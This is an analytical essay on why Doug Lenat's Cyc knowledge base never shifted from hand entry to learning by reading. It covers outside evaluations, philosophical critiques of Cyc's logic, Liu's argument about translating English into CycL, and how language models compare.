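The last two rows come from an experiment in *Common Sense Reasoning*, in which programs proposed about 150 rules and reviewers took seven hours to judge them. With light editing, this produced usable rules about three times as fast as a senior ontologist writing by hand, but without editing it was slower. If a rule takes 80 minutes to write by hand, as Lenat later estimated, the method was faster with or without editing. The programs found these rules by looking for patterns in 1,680 assertions about projects and staff that were already in Cyc, not by reading. One rule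 was that if somebody requests a certain share of a person's time for a task in that person's main project, the person will probably be assigned to the task for that share. The web reader looked only for simple facts, so it could not reduce the time spent on rules, the part of hand entry where there was most time to save.

The calculation leaves out the work of building the reader. For the 2005 web test, people picked 134 relations by trial and error and wrote 233 search templates for them. The calculation also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If half the proposals are wrong and a reviewer accepts one wrong proposal in ten, then 5 false assertions enter the knowledge base with every 50 true ones, an error rate of about 9 percent. In the rules experiment, two reviewers agreed about 90 percent of the time, so mistakes at that rate are plausible.

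Lenat's theory also predicts that $r(K)$ falls as the knowledge base grows. To test this, Cycorp would have had to run the same reader on a small Cyc and a large one and compare the accuracy or the checking time, but none of these experiments included that comparison.

The tests also did not measure what share of Cyc's knowledge had come from reading. The two web tests together yielded 188 facts that reviewers accepted, at a time when Cyc had more than three million assertions. In 2005, ten years after the forecast date, Matuszek and colleagues wrote that Cyc's original promise, a base of knowledge sufficient for humanlike learning from language, "has not yet been fulfilled". A year later, Shah and colleagues described adding knowledge to Cyc as a manual process "until very recently". Work on reading continued, and Cycorp lists a 2015 workshop paper on reading about molecular biology.

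## What outside examiners found and why the change did not come

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the very few outsiders who got to question Cyc. He had a short session with it in 1994, about a year before reading was due to take over from hand entry. Pratt wrote a report on the visit, which the programmer Hal Finney summarized on a mailing list in 2001.

Cyc was good at combining facts it already had, for instance to find inconsistencies between databases. But its knowledge was patchy. It included the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink, the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue.

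Pratt later complained, in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), that Cyc knew soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Finney's summary suggests how that could happen. Cyc had one link from lack of food to hunger and another from starvation to death:

$$\text{no food}\rightarrow\text{hunger}\qquad\qquad\text{starvation}\rightarrow\text{death}$$

Nobody had entered anything connecting hunger with starvation, so Cyc could not get from the first link to the second.

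Pratt had also prepared a list of questions. One of them, quoted in a student paper, Stoffer's *CYC: Building HAL* (2000), was how much taller Tom is than Harry, given the differences in height between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry, and whether Tom can be taller than himself. Pratt never put these questions to Cyc, and by Finney's account they were obviously too hard for it. They therefore show how much Pratt had expected of Cyc, but they can't be counted as questions it answered wrongly. Pratt concluded that those expectations had been too high.

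One short session with one version of a program proves little. The team had recently cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries, and anybody could have taken a few minutes to fill the gaps Pratt found. The important question is whether a new examiner would have kept finding others. Finney doubted that the threefold growth since 1994 had made much difference, and found no sign that the project had ever invited Pratt or another outsider back to check.

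Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. Each of about a dozen teams received 300 pages of technical data to program into its system, which then had to answer complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc outscored all the other systems put together. The result is evidence of good reasoning and skilled hand entry, but not of reading, because people had to put the 300 pages into the system.

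Two decades after Pratt's visit, outsiders still had little more evidence of what Cyc could do. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to AI built on explicit statements and rules, reviewed the field in 2015. In a passage quoted in Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), they wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents or abilities. Some organizations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not tell how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was specialized material such as medical records. A year later, Davis suggested that the Cyc team choose any task on which Cyc visibly excelled.

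Former employees have written about Cyc in online forums, mostly anonymously. One post quoted by Liu describes programmers hand-coding answers to get a demonstration working, and management then mistaking those answers for Cyc's own reasoning. This account is anecdotal, and other former employees remember real technical achievements.

### Did Cyc still know too little?

For years Lenat's explanation was that Cyc needed more knowledge before it could learn by reading. This is a reasonable explanation of what Pratt saw. Testing it against Cyc's later growth requires knowing how much knowledge would have been enough, and the project's estimates of that varied enormously.

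A 1991 magazine article quoted by Liu put the crossover at about 10 million facts, which Lenat hoped to reach in 1994 or 1995. But Liu also reports that, around 1990, Lenat and Guha thought their first million assertions covered 0.1 percent of common sense, and that priming required 10 to 50 percent. Taken literally, the lower figure gives

$$\frac{1\text{ million}}{0.001}\times 0.10=100\text{ million}$$

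and the higher one gives 500 million. Cyc had about 30 million assertions in 2022. That is three times the first threshold, and less than a third of the lowest value for the second.

Lenat could have defended the theory by holding to the larger numbers, but in 2015 he said the pump was nearly primed, and a year later he said Cyc was essentially done. By his own account, then, a shortage of common sense could no longer explain why Cyc was not learning mainly by reading. Somebody else could still argue that Cyc never had enough everyday knowledge, because most of the later assertions were about banks and terrorists. Without the evaluation that Davis and Marcus asked for, nobody outside the company can rule this out.

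### Was logic the wrong medium?

Other critics thought that more assertions would not help, because explicit statements in a formal language were the wrong way to store common sense. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made this case in 1991 in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that a representation's meaning depends on its context and use, so a store of explicit statements leaves out much of what matters. He also objected to the schedule, because Cyc's builders proposed to take only a few years to settle questions about the basic categories of the world that, in his words, "others spend lives on".

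Copeland, also a philosopher, examined Cyc's actual solutions in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). Lenat and Guha had defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and other gold things. Copeland imagined that all the gold in the universe vanished except for one person's gold teeth. The set of gold things would then be the set of those teeth, so by Cyc's definition the substance gold would be the same thing as the teeth.

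Copeland's objection to Cyc's treatment of causes is more serious. Cyc recorded "X causes Y" by attaching the label "causal" to an ordinary logical implication:

$$\mathrm{causal}(X\rightarrow Y)$$

In standard logic, $X\rightarrow Y$ is true whenever $Y$ is true, regardless of $X$. Suppose Freddie squashes a french fry with a fork. Then "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry is squashed" is true because the fry is squashed. A descending foot is also the sort of event that can squash a fry, so this account of causation allows someone to label the implication causal. A program that then reasons backward from the squashed fry will conclude that Dan's foot squashed it. Reading depends on identifying causes correctly. To understand Lenat's own example, in which the police arrest the demonstrators "because" they feared or advocated violence, a reader has to work out what caused the arrest.

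Copeland predicted that such mistakes would do little harm while the knowledge base was small but would disrupt it as it grew. Liu quotes Lenat as answering that a poor choice of categories only makes a knowledge base longer. A rival Japanese project divided the world into things with and without souls, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. It therefore required two statements that trees need water, where Cyc required one, but suffered no other harm.

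This answer works for gold, since few newspaper articles depend on what a substance ultimately is, but not for causes, because a wrong account of causation produces false conclusions. Still, Copeland was criticizing designs published around 1990, and no public test shows whether such errors multiplied later. The failures on record are also of a different kind, since Cycorp's web readers went wrong mostly on names and clipped phrases, well before any subtle reasoning about causes.

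Formal logic did slow the work in one way. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc quoted by Liu found that choosing the right context for an assertion could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. Like the final hand check, this step limits how much work reading can save. Forms avoided this step only because the template's author had already chosen the context.

### Getting from English to CycL

Liu locates the failure in translation from ordinary language into CycL, and argues that Lenat's theory contradicts itself on this point. The argument has six steps:

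1. CycL can express whatever everyday language expresses, so it can serve as a halfway point between any two languages.
2. Translating Japanese into English takes common sense, because a translator has to resolve ambiguous words and pronouns.
3. Turning CycL into English takes none. Cyc could do it by about 2000, with a dictionary and rules of grammar.
4. All the common sense in the translation must therefore go into the first half, from Japanese into CycL.
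5. According to Lenat, a neural network trained from scratch cannot have common sense, so it should fail at that half.
6. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would translate ordinary language into CycL.

The third step is not quite right, as an example from Lenat (1995) shows. Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when the kettle whistles, pours the water into a teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a program producing Japanese from CycL has to infer that the water has boiled, unless an earlier stage has already done so. Producing plain, wooden English takes much less inference of this kind, so the step is roughly true for the case Liu chose.

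The fourth step probably understates the difficulty. A translator can turn the English "they" into the German "sie" without deciding who is meant, but a translation into CycL has to specify who. Translating into CycL may therefore take more common sense than translating between two human languages, which would strengthen Liu's case.

The last two steps still conflict. Lenat and Marcus could resolve this by granting that language models learn a good deal of common sense from text. But then learning by reading does not require a hand-built knowledge base, and that supposed requirement was the whole reason for building one first.

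Liu also suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be put into any language like CycL, but the evidence for this is weaker. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc turning English into CycL, all of them easy, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps," but the company is secretive and may not have published harder ones. The software firm ABBYY spent over $80 million on translation through a similar intermediate language before deciding that it could not compete with Google's statistical methods, but this does not show that the approach was impossible.

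Cyc's builders had thought they were close. In 1994, according to Liu, Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc's grammar module properly handled about 75 percent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. When Cyc knew all the names in a sentence, it could usually work out the meaning as well. Even so, if each sentence has an independent 75 percent chance, the chance of getting through the grammar of a ten-sentence article without a failure is

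$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.06$$

or about one in eighteen. Handling sentences one by one is also easier than following an article. Ten years later Cycorp's tutoring tools still could not connect a pronoun to something in an earlier sentence.

Cyc grew from about half a million assertions in 1994 to about 30 million in 2022, but Cycorp still described unrestricted reading as beyond any AI. This weakens a reply Lenat might have made, that Cyc parsed poorly because it knew too little. The plan had assumed that knowledge of the world would make language tractable. The best-supported explanation is that language was a separate unsolved problem, and that adding facts about the world did not solve it.

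### Did contract work get in the way?

If only about half of Cycorp's funding moved the project forward, as Lenat estimated, contract work surely slowed it down. That does not explain the outcome, because the project received far more labor than it had planned for. Lenat and Feigenbaum had budgeted 200 person-years for hand entry, and by 2018 the project itself had used about 1,000. If half of that was wasted, the useful half was still

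$$\frac{0.5\times 1{,}000}{200}=2.5$$

times the original budget. Nor were all the contracts distractions. DARPA paid for the tutoring tools, which were exactly what the 1990 forecast called for.

### What language models show

Lenat held that word statistics could not resolve the pronoun in sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Researchers later used pairs of such sentences to create a test, the Winograd schema challenge, which Lenat regarded as a touchstone of real understanding. Liu notes that in March 2020 Lenat was still drawing attention to a study in which language models did poorly on a larger set of these problems.

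By then, systems built on language models had already beaten the original test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, reports that such systems had passed 90 percent accuracy by 2019. They had extra training on similar problems, so the score alone does not prove broad common sense. But language models have since become far more capable across everyday subjects. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues state that the models perform very well on tasks requiring knowledge about the world. These researchers argue for more hand-curated knowledge, and one of them, Michael Witbrock, helped build Cyc's tools for acquiring knowledge, so they had no motive to overstate what language models can do.

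Liu tries to put a number on how much of language these systems have captured. Choosing freely among 26 letters and a space takes $\log_2 27\approx 4.75$ bits per character. English actually carries about 0.8 bits, because so much of it is predictable, and neural networks get down to about 1.0. They have therefore captured

$$\frac{4.75-1.0}{4.75-0.8}\approx 95\%$$

of the predictability. This is weak evidence about common sense, since much of what makes text predictable is spelling and grammar. A sentence of 100 characters carries about 80 bits, and choosing between the police and the demonstrators takes only one. The direct tests say more.

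Language models learn from text, but they did not fulfill the 1990 forecast. They store what they learn in numerical weights rather than in assertions that a person can inspect, and they need more text and computing power than anyone had in 1990. Starting with hand-entered knowledge may have been a sensible bet at that time. But Lenat's claim was about learning in general, and language models have learned a great deal without starting from hand-entered knowledge.

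Lenat and Marcus replied in 2023 that language models lack explicit reasoning that people can check. Cyc can list the assertions and rules behind an answer. A language model can write out reasons too, but they may not be what produced the answer. Lenat proposed building a common-sense engine like Cyc into language models, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

Part of this objection no longer holds, because language models now write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model's account of its own thinking. But the computer checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Mathematicians agree on their premises, whereas everyday reasoning depends on statements such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases", and no proof checker can establish that these are true or when they have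 exceptions. Somebody still has to vouch for them, as Cycorp's staff were doing by hand.

Chaudhri and colleagues want to share that work. Their paper, from a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, proposes an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Each statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds. Unlike Cyc, the collection would be public, and contributors could use different formal languages, or even unambiguous English, without first agreeing on an ideal one.

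Some of the paper's arguments for curated knowledge are out of date, such as the claim that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic. Others concern problems that Cyc's builders would have recognized. For example, a bottle contains wine and wine contains alcohol, but in different senses of "contains", and current formal theories have no way to use the surrounding text to tell the senses apart. Chaudhri and colleagues think that language models could help to write the formal statements, though they call this research area under-explored. That would reverse the order Lenat planned, since systems that had already learned from text would help to build the explicit knowledge base. One proposed way to evaluate the collection is to measure whether adding it improves a system's performance on a set of tasks. Davis and Marcus could find no published test of this kind for Cyc.
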